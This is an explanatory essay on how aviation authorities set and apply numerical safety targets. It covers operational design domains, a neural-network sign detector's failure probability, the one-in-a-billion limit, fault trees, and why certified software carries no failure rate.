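# Reliability over an operational domain as the basis for approving safety-critical systems

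## What a failure probability over an operational domain means

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can injure or kill people, such as an aircraft's flight controls or a reactor's shutdown system. A public authority has to approve such a system before it enters service, and the approval applies to stated conditions of use. In aerospace, approval also depends partly on an upper limit on how often the system may fail across those conditions. For failures that would destroy an airliner, the limit is about one per billion flight hours. The failure rate depends on both the system and the conditions it meets.

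*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of an emergency braking and warning system for aircraft on the ground. "No Entry" signs mark the parts of an airport that an aircraft must stay out of, such as a taxiway meant for traffic in the other direction. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead. A neural network, a program fitted to example images, classifies each image as containing such a sign or not. Further software confirms a sign if enough of the results for twelve images are positive, and the system then warns the crew. Engineers call the network and the processing around it a learned component. At 30 knots, the top taxiing speed in the example, an aircraft covers the maximum detection distance of 85 metres in about five and a half seconds, so a late confirmation is of little use. The pilot's own lookout remains the main safeguard,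 and the system is a backup for when the crew is distracted. The failure considered here is a missed sign.

### Stating the conditions of use

To say how often the detector misses a sign, someone must first state where and when aircraft will use it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls these conditions the operational domain. Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, defines the term as the operating conditions in which a system should function as intended. The practice is older than the term, and European certification rules for large aeroplanes already require manufacturers to identify operating and environmental conditions, including abnormal and emergency situations. For the sign detector, the domain might be taxiing on paved surfaces at up to 30 knots, by day, in dry weather or rain.

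A description at that level is too coarse for choosing training images, so EASA adds an operational design domain (ODD) for the learned component itself. The ODD specifies the operating parameters, the "range and distribution" within which the component must work, and the dependencies between the parameters. Here the parameters might include the height of the sun, the wetness of the surface and the angle to the sign.

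EASA adapted its wording from SAE J3016, a standard on driving automation. For road vehicles, the ODD is the set of conditions, such as geography or time of day, in which a driving system may operate. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla, Pai and Escorihuela, 2023) contrasts the scenario-based approach that developers of self-driving cars use to build an ODD with its own approach for aircraft, which starts from parameters and categories of data.

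"Distribution" is the most important word in EASA's definition for a failure probability. A range gives the conditions that can occur, while the operational profile gives the probability of each condition or input in real use. Two airports can have conditions within the same ranges but very different profiles.

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) separate an ODD's list of parameters and ranges from the relations between the parameters. Some of the ranges are evident, they write, but the relations can be almost impossible to define beforehand, for instance when they depend on weather. They therefore build the ODD from recorded data. Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point with a zone of influence around it, and a new condition counts as inside the ODD if the combined influence of the anchors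 there exceeds a threshold. The method captures combinations that an expert might not think of, but it doesn't produce a profile of how often each condition occurs. The number of times a condition appears in the records is kept as evidence of coverage but doesn't affect the shape of the ODD, so someone still has to estimate the frequencies.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) proposes tables for documenting both kinds of domain, on the grounds that EASA makes them central to its approach without giving developers further guidance on how to define them. The definitions themselves may still change, since EASA (2026) took comments on a proposed Issue 03 until 12 August.

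### Where the chance comes from

Let *x* be an input (here, an image), *X* the set of all inputs that the component can receive in its domain, and Pr(*x*) the probability of *x* under the operational profile. Pai defines the failure probability of a trained model *f* as

$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x \in X} \Pr(x)\,\mathbf{1}_f(x)$$

where $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ equals 1 if the model's response to *x* is wrong and 0 if it is right. In words: add up the probabilities of all the inputs on which the model fails. If the network goes wrong only on signs half hidden by snow, always goes wrong on those, and such images make up one in ten thousand of those it receives, its failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The same figure is the share of wrong responses in an endless run of inputs drawn from the profile.

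A network that no longer learns in service is deterministic, which means that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. It can still have a failure probability, because nobody knows which image the camera will deliver next. The formula therefore assigns each input a fixed 0 or 1 and applies probability only to which inputs arrive.

The same reasoning settles an older question about whether conventional software can have a failure probability. Engineers call a failure random when it comes from physical wear or chance, as when a camera connector corrodes. A systematic failure comes from a design error and recurs whenever its trigger recurs. Every missed sign that stems from the network's training is a systematic failure. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* argues that probability applies to both kinds, because it is uncertain when an input that triggers a given fault will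 arrive and cause the next failure. The measures of reliability are therefore the same, although the statistical models used to estimate them generally differ. The remedies also differ. A spare camera helps if a connector corrodes, but a second copy of the same network gives the same wrong answer when it receives the same image. As Pai notes, aviation's guidelines for conventional software have so far deliberately left out failure probabilities. They rely on rigorous development instead.

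The sum leaves out the order in which failures occur. Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* gives experimental and theoretical evidence that failing inputs in conventional programs lie in contiguous regions. In a real-time system, each input tends to resemble the one before, so the inputs are still near a failing region just after a failure and are probably far from it after a long run without one. If the inputs follow a random walk, the probability of failure falls as the time since the last failure grows.

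Bishop's evidence does not concern neural networks, but the point about order also applies to the sign detector, because successive images from a moving aircraft are nearly alike. Misses scattered over many approaches would have almost no effect, since the confirmation step tolerates a few misses among its twelve images. The same number of misses concentrated in one approach would prevent the system from confirming the sign, even though the average per image is the same.

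### An example with three conditions

In practice nobody can sum over individual images, so engineers group the inputs into conditions, estimate how often the system fails in each, and weight each estimate by the time the system spends in that condition. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| Condition | Share of operating hours | Failures per hour in that condition | Contribution to the average |
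|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 0.90 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rain | 9.9% | 10⁻⁵ | 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low sun on a wet surface | 0.1% | 10⁻² | 10.00 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Whole domain | 100% | | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

About 84% of the expected failures come from 0.1% of the hours. An analyst who overlooked low sun on a wet surface would add only the first two rows and get 1.9 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of about six. Low sun and a wet surface are each within the range of their own parameter, and only the combination causes trouble. EASA uses the term "novelty" for a related problem, a data point that passes as inside the ODD only because the description lacks a parameter that would have excluded it. If glare off the ground is not among the parameters, the description does not distinguish the third row from the others.

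Routine operation would not reveal the omission quickly. A thousand hours drawn from this profile contain about one hour of low sun on a wet surface, and the system has a 99% chance of getting through that hour without a failure.

The worst region of a domain can be far more dangerous than the average, and in the example its risk per hour is more than 800 times as high. Pai describes aerospace's numerical objectives as upper limits on the mean probability of an adverse event per flight, usually normalised by exposure. A system can therefore meet its objective while exposing the people on a few flights to a risk that no authority would accept as a general rule. This is defensible if the aim is to limit the total number of accidents. It is much less defensible for an airline that often operates in the worst region because its home airport faces the winter sun across a wet apron.

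The average is also different for that airline. If low sun on a wet surface makes up 1% of its hours instead of 0.1%, the average rises to about 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than eight times the original, even though the software is unchanged. The profile can also shift for a single operator as routes and seasons change. Pai therefore ties the failure probability to a period over which the distribution of inputs is stable.

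An authority can exclude the bad condition from the domain. Prohibiting use in low sun on wet surfaces would bring the average down to 1.9 × 10⁻⁶. This works only if someone has identified the condition and the crew or the aircraft can recognise it when they meet it.

The authority usually considers a design and its use separately. Type certification accepts a design, in this case an aircraft type with the sign detector on board. Operational approval permits a particular operator to use it in particular conditions, perhaps only by day or only at certain airports. The manufacturer has to assume an operational profile to calculate a failure probability, but the operator's routes determine the real profile, so a probability that was correct at certification can be wrong for a given airline.

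### Hours, demands and confidence

The table uses a failure rate, the expected number of failures per hour of operation, which suits functions that run continuously, such as guidance during a landing. Other functions act only occasionally, such as a reactor's shutdown system, which may go unused for years. For these, the useful figure is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when called upon. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, includes both measures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* describes an annex to the standard that counts evidence in either failure-free demands or failure-free hours.

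The sign warning is an on-demand function because it is needed only when a sign comes into view. Converting between failures per demand and failures per hour requires knowing how often demands occur, which is part of the profile. Pai's example assumes two signs per four-hour flight, or one demand every two hours. If the system missed one sign in ten thousand, it would miss 5 × 10⁻⁵ signs per flight hour. At an airport with twice as many signs, the hourly figure would double but the figure per demand would not change.

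Confidence is a separate quantity from failure probability. If an engineer reports 95% confidence that the failure probability per demand is below 10⁻⁴, the 10⁻⁴ is a claim about the detector in its domain, and the 95% is how strongly the evidence supports that claim. More testing can raise the confidence, or support a tighter bound at the same confidence, without changing the detector. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, argue for treating confidence formally because hardly anyone can assert a reliability claim with certainty and much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge. A detector might miss only one sign in ten million even though the available evidence supports nothing better than one in a thousand. The evidence can also support a failure probability lower than the true one when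 it comes from a profile that omits some operating conditions.

### Failures that nobody can list

The classical way to obtain a failure probability for a complex system starts from a list of possible failures rather than a sum over inputs. In a fault tree, a standard method, engineers take an unwanted event, such as a missing warning, and work down to the component failures that could cause it. They assign each failure a probability and combine the probabilities according to whether the design fails when either of two components fails or only when both do. An event missing from the tree adds nothing to the result, so the result is only as complete as the list. For hardware, engineers can get close to a complete list because a part has a limited number of ways to break. A connector, for example, can lose contact or short-circuit, and records from similar connectors show how often each happens.

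A learned component has no such list. The sign detector is simply required to detect signs. Ideally it would compute what Pai calls the true function, which assigns the right answer to every possible image. That function is usually unknown, which is why developers train a network on examples. The network agrees with the true function on most images but differs on some. These errors occupy scattered regions of input space and result from fitting a large function to a limited sample. Designers didn't choose them, and the requirements don't list them. Conventional software also has failure regions, but a programmer who finds one can usually trace it to a particular mistake in the code or the requirements. With a network there is often no such mistake, and retraining to remove one error can move others.

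Searching for the regions one by one is not feasible either, because even a small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades can take about 10²⁴⁰⁸² forms. A tester also cannot safely assume that a correct answer on one image covers its neighbours, because small perturbations of an input can lead to large changes in the output, as in EASA's definition of an evasion attack.

Engineers can still name many hazards in advance. For this detector they would list glare, dirt on the lens and a partly hidden sign, and the list would help them decide which images to collect. Pai goes further and argues that failures on abnormal or slightly disturbed inputs come from an inadequate definition of the ODD and its distribution, just as aviation already treats a lack of robustness in ordinary software as a fault in the requirements. If so, a better description of the domain would let engineers anticipate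 many of the unexpected failures through analysis, but not all of them. Pai divides a model's expected error into a part due to lack of robustness and a remainder due to imperfect generalisation, meaning wrong answers on new inputs from the domain as described. Even a perfect description of the ODD would not remove the errors due to imperfect generalisation.

Pai's fault tree for the braking system therefore has a single entry for the learned component, "malfunction of sign detection", which covers every way the component can get a sign wrong. Pai acknowledges that this departs from conventional practice, which allows only hardware failures with known rates at that level of the tree. Like any other entry, this one needs a probability. Because the tree lists no mechanisms beneath it, that probability has to come from an estimate of the sum over inputs.

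## How aerospace sets numerical safety targets

Pai's fault tree needs a probability for a missed sign, and an authority needs a limit to compare it with. For large aeroplanes, the limits are based on rule 25.1309 on equipment and systems, which has closely matching American and European versions. The rule covers failure conditions, which are effects on the aircraft or the people in it caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all cockpit displays. It requires a catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable" but gives no numbers, apart from one limit on hidden failures.

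The numbers for these terms come from guidance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024) is a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular that describes one acceptable way of complying. It doesn't have the force of law, and a manufacturer may propose another method. The European guidance, which is also optional, is part of EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, a compilation of certification rules from 25.1301 onwards.

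### Where one in a billion comes from

The two agencies give essentially the same derivation of the limit for catastrophic conditions:

1. In the past, serious accidents from operational and airframe-related causes happened about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
2. The aircraft's systems caused about 10% of them, which gives 10⁻⁷ per hour.
3. A new design should do no worse, so all its catastrophic system failures together may reach 10⁻⁷ per hour.
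4. An aircraft has about a hundred potential catastrophic failure conditions.
5. Each condition gets an equal share, which is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

Only the first two steps describe past events, and they do so loosely. EASA cites historical evidence for the accident rate. According to the FAA, the British authority "roughly estimated" the 10% when it drew up the standard for Concorde in the 1960s. The third step is a policy that safety should not get worse. The hundred conditions are an assumption that EASA says was made "arbitrarily", and nothing in the accident record requires the shares to be equal.

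The last two steps solved a practical problem. Engineers can't tell whether an aircraft meets a total of 10⁻⁷ until they have analysed every system on it and added up the results. The Concorde standard set that total without a separate number for each catastrophic condition, and the British authority found this process onerous and somewhat impractical. It therefore introduced the fixed share of 10⁻⁹ for each condition in its later general requirements, and the FAA adopted the same values in 1982. With a fixed share, the landing gear team can finish its analysis without waiting for the flight controls team.

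With a fixed limit for each condition, the total depends on a guess about the number of catastrophic conditions. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, would have a combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the ceiling in step 3, although every condition passed. The total can also be below the ceiling, since many conditions on a real aircraft will be far below their limits. The fixed share replaced a calculation of the total, so an excess could go unnoticed.

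The figure has since been extended to aircraft that the original calculation did not cover. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that EASA plans to apply 10⁻⁹ to electric vertical take-off aircraft that carry passengers over congested areas. The federation attributes the hundred conditions to a typical large aircraft. A small electric aircraft may have more or fewer, so applying the limit to it needs another justification, such as giving its passengers the same protection as airline passengers.

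### Severity classes

Less serious failure conditions are allowed to occur more often. The guidance sorts them into classes and gives each class a term from the rule and a numerical limit on how often such conditions may occur.

| Class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on people | Must be no more likely than | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | Some discomfort, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | about 10⁻³ |
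| Major | Significantly smaller margins | Distress and possibly injuries, much more work for the crew | Remote | about 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew, or a crew too burdened to rely on | Extremely remote | about 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Usually loss of the aircraft | Multiple deaths | Extremely improbable | about 10⁻⁹ |

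There is also a class for failures with no effect on safety, which has no limit. For minor conditions the number is only a reference, and manufacturers don't have to calculate anything. From there, each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of a hundred. The derivation above supports only the last row, though the regular spacing is convenient.

The limits are also approximate. The FAA words them as "on the order of" each value because data on component failure rates are seldom precise enough to calculate an accurate probability. It may accept a calculated probability of up to twice the limit for a major failure condition, and up to three times the limit for the two strictest classes.

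"Extremely improbable" is also defined in words, as a condition not expected to occur in the entire operating life of all aircraft of the type. A hypothetical fleet of 2,000 aircraft that each fly 50,000 hours would fly 100 million hours in total. A condition at 10⁻⁹ per hour would have an expected count of 0.1 over those hours, which roughly agrees with the definition in words. If there were a hundred such conditions, all at their limits, the fleet would be expected to lose about ten aircraft, even though each condition would be extremely improbable by definition.

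### What "average probability per flight hour" averages

The FAA defines the unit in the table as the number of times the condition is predicted to occur in the life of all aircraft of the type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Engineers normally calculate it from one typical flight:

$$\text{average probability per flight hour} = \frac{\Pr(\text{condition occurs during a flight of average length})}{\text{average length in hours}}$$

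If the average flight lasts four hours and the condition has a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁹ on such a flight, its average probability per flight hour is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Accident rates can also be given per departure or per million flights, but the International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because exposure time relates best to people's lives. Hours work badly for dangers that last only a few minutes. Suppose a failure can matter only during landing and has a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Dividing by a four-hour flight would give 10⁻⁹, just within the limit, and an aircraft with longer routes would look safer still without any change to its landings. The FAA prevents this by applying the limit per flight in such cases and dividing by one hour whatever the length of the flight. This gives 4 × 10⁻⁹, which is too high even with the factor-of-three tolerance.

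A calculation for the average flight can also miss hazards that depend on flight length. For example, a slow fluid leak might be harmless for four hours but critical after eight. In such cases, the FAA asks for a better model of the flight.

There is a further restriction on averaging, and it bears directly on the operational domain. If an aircraft's design is meant for a particular condition, such as landing in very low visibility, the analyst should usually give that condition a probability of 1. Fog may affect only one landing in a hundred, but the manufacturer can't multiply the failure probability by 0.01 on that account. For various other operational and environmental conditions the FAA publishes accepted probabilities, and a manufacturer may propose its own if it has valid statistics and accounts for any dependence between the condition and the failure. (The criteria for automatic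 landing go further and add a limit for cases in which one variable is at its worst value.)

The sign detector averages about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour over the whole domain. But if an authority treated low sun on a wet surface as a condition the system was designed for, the relevant figure would be the failure rate in that condition, 10⁻² per hour. So a manufacturer can't always average over the whole domain, even when the objective is written as an average.

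### No single failure

In addition to the numerical target, rule 25.1309 requires that no single failure cause a catastrophic failure condition. Designers have to assume that any one component or connection will fail during any one flight, however unlikely that is, and design the aircraft to survive it.

Before they used numerical probabilities, authorities judged aircraft systems mainly against this principle and related fail-safe principles. As aircraft gained more safety-critical functions, it became harder to tell whether a complex system had enough backup, so the FAA began assigning probabilities to system failures to help with that judgement. In its 1988 circular, the FAA presented the numerical ranges as support for experienced engineering judgement and a supplement to qualitative analyses and tests, and it takes the same position in its 2024 circular.

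The two requirements belong together because a very low failure probability is hard to verify for a single part. Suppose a valve's failure would destroy the aircraft, and the manufacturer calculates its probability as 10⁻¹⁰ on a one-hour flight. A rival design uses two independent valves, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁵, and loses the aircraft only if both fail. The calculated probability of losing the aircraft is the same for both designs, but the rule permits only the second. The case for the single valve depends entirely on one claim about a failure too rare for anyone to have seen often enough to measure its rate. Ordinary records can support a figure of 10⁻⁵, so the two-valve design needs only two moderate claims and a good argument that the valves fail independently.

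The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. A second copy of the sign detector's network therefore does not count as protection against errors in the network, because both copies would fail on the same image.

Hidden failures also weaken a backup. If one of the two valves has been stuck for months and nobody knows, the aircraft is already one failure away from disaster. For pairs of failures like this, the rule first requires the manufacturer to show that more redundancy is impractical. The combined probability of the hidden failures must then be at most 1 in 1,000, and the remaining failure must be remote, meaning about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The product of these limits, 10⁻⁸ per hour, still exceeds the overall limit, so the manufacturer has to tighten one of them. The FAA's examples are 1 in 1,000 combined with 10⁻⁶ per hour,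 or 1 in 10,000 combined with 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The principle has exceptions. Separate rules cover an engine rotor that bursts through its casing, for instance, and a manufacturer may disregard a failure that any knowledgeable and experienced person would agree won't happen. The FAA does not allow probabilistic methods for this judgement, because a manufacturer could otherwise justify a single point of failure by calculating a sufficiently small probability.

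Several weaknesses of the calculation explain this caution. It depends on assumptions about how parts fail, how long a fault stays hidden and whether two failures are independent. Neither agency considers it currently feasible to assign probabilities to errors by crews or maintenance staff. Mistakes in requirements and design have no known rate, unlike bearing wear, so manufacturers address them through development assurance, which varies in rigour with the severity of the potential failure. The FAA does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that a supposedly extremely improbable condition can occur.

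The probability requirements don't apply to some equipment. Aircraft evacuations can happen in so many different circumstances that EASA and the FAA could not define scenarios for calculating the probability that escape slides or emergency lights fail when needed. Both agencies instead require particular design features or specific reliability demonstrations.

### Targets for a whole operation

Rule 25.1309 sets limits for an aircraft's own systems. Authorities have also set limits for whole operations, where the outcome depends on other traffic or on the people below.

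**Vertical separation.** Airliners above 29,000 feet used to keep 2,000 feet apart vertically. Since the late 1990s, authorities have reduced this to 1,000 feet between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so that more aircraft can fly, and fly at efficient heights. For this change, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, set a target level of safety of 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per aircraft flight hour from errors in height-keeping equipment, and 5 × 10⁻⁹ once human errors, such as climbing without clearance, are included. The people aboard bear the risk, and one collision counts as two accidents. ICAO's experts worked broadly from past rates of fatal accidents, projected them forward on the expectation that flying would become safer, and allotted a small share of the projected rate to loss of vertical separation.

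A collision-risk model connects the target to things that engineers can measure. It descends from work by P. G. Reich in the 1960s. In simplified form, for aircraft that meet head-on at neighbouring levels of the same route, it is

$$N = n \times P_y \times P_z$$

where *N* is the accident rate, *n* is how many aircraft at a neighbouring level each aircraft passes per hour, *P*<sub>y</sub> is the probability that two passing aircraft overlap sideways, and *P*<sub>z</sub> is the probability that they overlap vertically although they should be 1,000 feet apart. ICAO's reference values are 2.5 passings per hour, a *P*<sub>z</sub> of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and sideways errors with a standard deviation of 550 metres. For aircraft with 60-metre wingspans, those errors give a *P*<sub>y</sub> of about 0.06. The product is about 2.6 × 10⁻⁹, close to the target.

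In the model, if satellite navigation cuts sideways errors to 50 metres, *P*<sub>y</sub> rises to about 0.6 and the accident rate becomes about ten times as high, even though every aircraft holds its height as well as before. The rate rises because aircraft that follow the centre of a route precisely are more likely to be directly above one another. This is one reason why crews on some oceanic routes deliberately fly slightly to the right of the centreline. A component that performs better can therefore make the operation more dangerous, which the component's failure rate alone would not show.

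**Drones.** A small drone has nobody on board, so a crash is not necessarily catastrophic. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of experts from national aviation authorities, publishes a method for judging drone flights called Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). SORA's target is about one death on the ground per million flight hours, chosen so that drones add no more danger than crewed aircraft do. It sets separate targets for mid-air collisions, and these are stricter where a drone could meet an airliner.

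The ground target becomes a requirement on the drone only when someone specifies where it will fly. The expected deaths per hour are roughly the rate at which the drone goes out of control, multiplied by the lethal area of a crash and the population density. For example, if a hypothetical drone with a lethal area of 50 square metres crashed in a suburb with 1,000 people per square kilometre, it would kill 0.05 people on average, so it may go out of control at most once in 50,000 hours. Over farmland with ten people per square kilometre, the limit is once in 500 hours. In practice, operators usually look up a class by the drone's size and the population below instead of doing this calculation. The class leads to a level of assurance, and each higher level corresponds to a roughly tenfold lower rate of loss of control.

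Bystanders have not chosen the risk, and the target per flight hour does not limit the total risk to any one neighbourhood. A delivery company that exactly met the target while flying 100,000 hours a year over the same suburb would kill someone there about once in ten years.

**Space launches.** The FAA also licenses commercial space launches in the United States, under part 450 of its space transportation regulations. Expected casualties (deaths and serious injuries) across the whole public may not exceed 10⁻⁴ per launch. No individual member of the public may have more than a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty per launch. These limits do not cover people on board the rocket.

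The analyst calculates expected casualties by multiplying the probability of each type of failure by the area its debris would endanger and the density of people there, then adding the results. If a rocket had a 2% chance of breaking up over land with ten people per square kilometre, and its debris endangered 500 square metres, that failure alone would contribute 10⁻⁴ expected casualties. The same rocket could fail far more often over an almost empty ocean and still meet the limit. The limit therefore mainly constrains the flight path, the closed areas and the means of ending a flight that goes astray.

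The number came from earlier practice. Previous FAA rules followed the US Air Force's launch ranges and allowed 3 × 10⁻⁵ each for debris, toxic gases and distant blast effects. In 2016 the FAA replaced these limits with a single limit of 10⁻⁴, slightly above their sum of 9 × 10⁻⁵.

| Target | Who bears the risk | Limit | How it was chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One catastrophic failure condition | People on the aircraft, mainly | 10⁻⁹ occurrences per flight hour | Past accidents, divided by an assumed hundred conditions |
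| Vertical separation | People on both aircraft | 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour from all causes | Projection from past accidents, with a share for this hazard |
| Drones (SORA, ground risk) | People on the ground | about 10⁻⁶ deaths per flight hour | Comparison with crewed aviation |
| US launches | The public as a whole | 10⁻⁴ casualties per launch | Earlier launch-range practice, later combined and rounded |

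Comparing the exponents without their units would be misleading, because the airliner limit counts accidents and the drone target counts deaths. If all the systems on an airliner with 150 people together caused one fatal accident per ten million hours and everybody died, the expected toll would be 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour, fifteen times the drone target. Airline passengers have also chosen to fly, while people on the ground generally haven't chosen to be exposed to drones.

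### Requirement, budget or value judgement

One can read 10⁻⁹ as a measured requirement, like a maximum weight, and the definitions favour this reading. An average probability per flight hour is a number of events divided by a number of hours, which anyone could in principle calculate once the last aircraft of a type has retired. A manufacturer who calls a condition extremely improbable is making a prediction that an accident can refute. For vertical separation, regional agencies estimate the risk from measured heights and reported errors and compare it with the target. Some have found that the risk in their region exceeds the target, mostly because of human errors. Authorities also track engine-shutdown rates.

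The comparison fails for a single catastrophic condition because there are too few flight hours. Over the invented fleet's 100 million hours, a condition that occurred ten times as often as the limit allows would have a 37% chance of never occurring. A clean record would therefore be weak evidence that the condition meets the limit, although an accident could show that it probably does not.

The FAA describes the values as something closer to a design budget. It says they serve only to evaluate "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard and don't represent its goals or expectations for accident rates. The best argument for this reading is the derivation, which divides an assumed total into a hundred equal shares, as one would divide a budget, and makes little sense as anything else. A budget is also useful when the total is uncertain. If an analysis gives 10⁻⁶ for a catastrophic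 condition, the designer knows that the system needs another channel or an earlier warning of faults, even if the limit is off by a factor of three.

The FAA has kept the Concorde values because it judges that the safety airliners achieve in service is still acceptable. That safety record is good evidence for the whole practice, including fail-safe design and qualitative review. It provides little evidence for the values alone, because no comparable fleet has flown with them but without the rest of the practice.

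Another view is that the choice of safety level is a value judgement, not a matter of measurement or engineering. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* says that how safe a system needs to be depends on what risk society accepts, usually as judged by regulators, while achieving and demonstrating that level are tasks for engineers. Rule 25.1309 contains several such value judgements. Regulators could have required new aircraft to be ten times as safe as old ones instead of no worse. They could also have set a stricter limit for larger aircraft, but the guidance treats an accident with two deaths as catastrophic and has no higher class for one with three hundred. Accident data could not settle either choice. The weakness of this view is that value judgements alone do not limit how strict a target people may ask for. The same paper mentions a figure of 10⁻¹² failures per hour in connection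 with some railway applications, a thousand times stricter than the aircraft limit, but its main argument is that only relatively modest levels can be justified scientifically.

The target level seems to be a value judgement, and its division among a hundred failure conditions is a budget, but a manufacturer that declares a condition extremely improbable is still making a factual claim. The sharpest practical disagreement is over which failures count against the number. If the number is a budget for failures with known rates, analysts can leave out software design errors and control them through rigorous development, as aviation does now. If it is a limit on how often the condition actually occurs, they have to include every cause. Pai's fault tree takes the second approach. It includes a malfunction of the sign detector, a learned component, and so needs a probability for that component's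 errors.

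## Fault analysis for hardware and development rigour for software

A manufacturer carries out a safety assessment to compare a design with these limits. Two documents from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe how the industry does this. *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), known as ARP4754B, covers the whole development process, and *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, covers the safety analyses within it. The FAA recognises these methods as valid if the manufacturer applies them correctly, but doesn't require them.

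The assessment runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers list the functions of the aircraft, then those of each system, and ask what happens if a function stops or goes wrong. This is the functional hazard assessment, which assigns each failure condition to a severity class.
2. They take a proposed design and divide the allowed probability among its parts, so that each part has its own target. They then check that the targets, when combined, still meet the overall limit.
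3. Once the design is final, they repeat the analysis with the failure rates of the actual parts and look for anything that could defeat a part and its backup together.
4. They put the results for all the systems together, because several failures that are minor or major individually can be hazardous in combination.

The first step depends heavily on judgement. Engineers do it early, before they know how the system will work inside, and everything later relies on the class they choose. Pai's example classes the loss of the sign warning as minor because the pilot is still looking out of the window. That classification would be wrong if pilots came to rely on the warning and looked out less. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a similar change in reliance on a moving map display, which is generally not critical to a flight until the pilot starts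 to depend on it.

### A small fault tree

Suppose an aircraft has a main and a standby hydraulic system, and crashes if both fail. The main system fails if its pump fails or its line leaks. The standby system fails if its pump fails or its valve sticks. Flights last two hours. The crew notices at once when the main system fails, but a fault in the standby system stays hidden until mechanics test that system, which they do every 100 hours.

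| Failure | Rate per hour | Hours exposed | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pump fails | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Main line leaks | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 | 0.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Standby pump fails | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Standby valve sticks | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

Either of the first two failures is enough to lose the main system, so an OR gate joins them, and the analyst adds their probabilities to get 1.6 × 10⁻⁵. (Adding is a good approximation when the probabilities are small.) Another OR gate gives 5 × 10⁻⁴ for the standby system just before a test, when a hidden fault is most likely. The aircraft crashes only if both systems fail, so the top of the tree is an AND gate, and the analyst multiplies the two probabilities to get 8 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

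This is four times the limit for a catastrophic condition, and more than the FAA's tolerance allows. If mechanics test the standby system every 20 hours instead, its failure probability drops to 10⁻⁴ and the result drops to 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, so the design passes with the same parts.

The multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. If both drew fluid from one tank that emptied once in ten million hours, that event alone would add 10⁻⁷ per hour, 125 times as much as the rest of the tree. Sharing the tank would also break the rule against single failures.

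A total probability within the limit doesn't guarantee approval either. In an FAA example, the probabilities of seven combinations of failures on a 2.5-hour flight add up to about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, which is within the limit. The design still fails the separate rules on hidden faults. One hidden fault has a probability of 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Another leaves the aircraft dependent on a part that fails 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, twice the permitted rate.

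### Where the rates come from

The failure rates in a real fault tree come mainly from experience with the same or similar parts in a similar environment. The FAA wants each rate to include every cause of failure and to apply to a mature part, after early defects have appeared and before wear begins. If an important figure can't be validated, the manufacturer has to make the analysis or the design more cautious, or show that the conclusion holds despite the uncertainty. Service data collected later can justify removing some of that caution, for example by allowing longer intervals between checks.

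In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers list the ways each part can fail and work out what each failure would do to the system. This has limits even for hardware, and the FAA considers an exhaustive part-by-part list infeasible for modern microcircuits. One accepted workaround is to assume that every failure of the circuit has the effect under study. If a circuit fails once in a million hours, the analyst can enter that whole rate in the fault tree without knowing how many of those failures would be harmful.

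### Why software has no number

Suppose a program activates the standby system when the main pressure drops. The computer running it can go into the fault tree with a failure rate like any other part, but the program normally can't, because all its failures are systematic.

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a warning from DO-178C, the aviation industry's 2011 standard for airborne software, that developing software to one of the standard's levels "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as a program's structure or the rate at which testers find defects, because its committee did not think any method then available gave trustworthy results.

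Leaving the program out of the calculation is the same as giving it a failure probability of zero. If the program failed to bring in the standby system one time in a thousand, the aircraft would crash 8 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour, ten times the rate in the fault tree that passed. The omission therefore needs some other justification.

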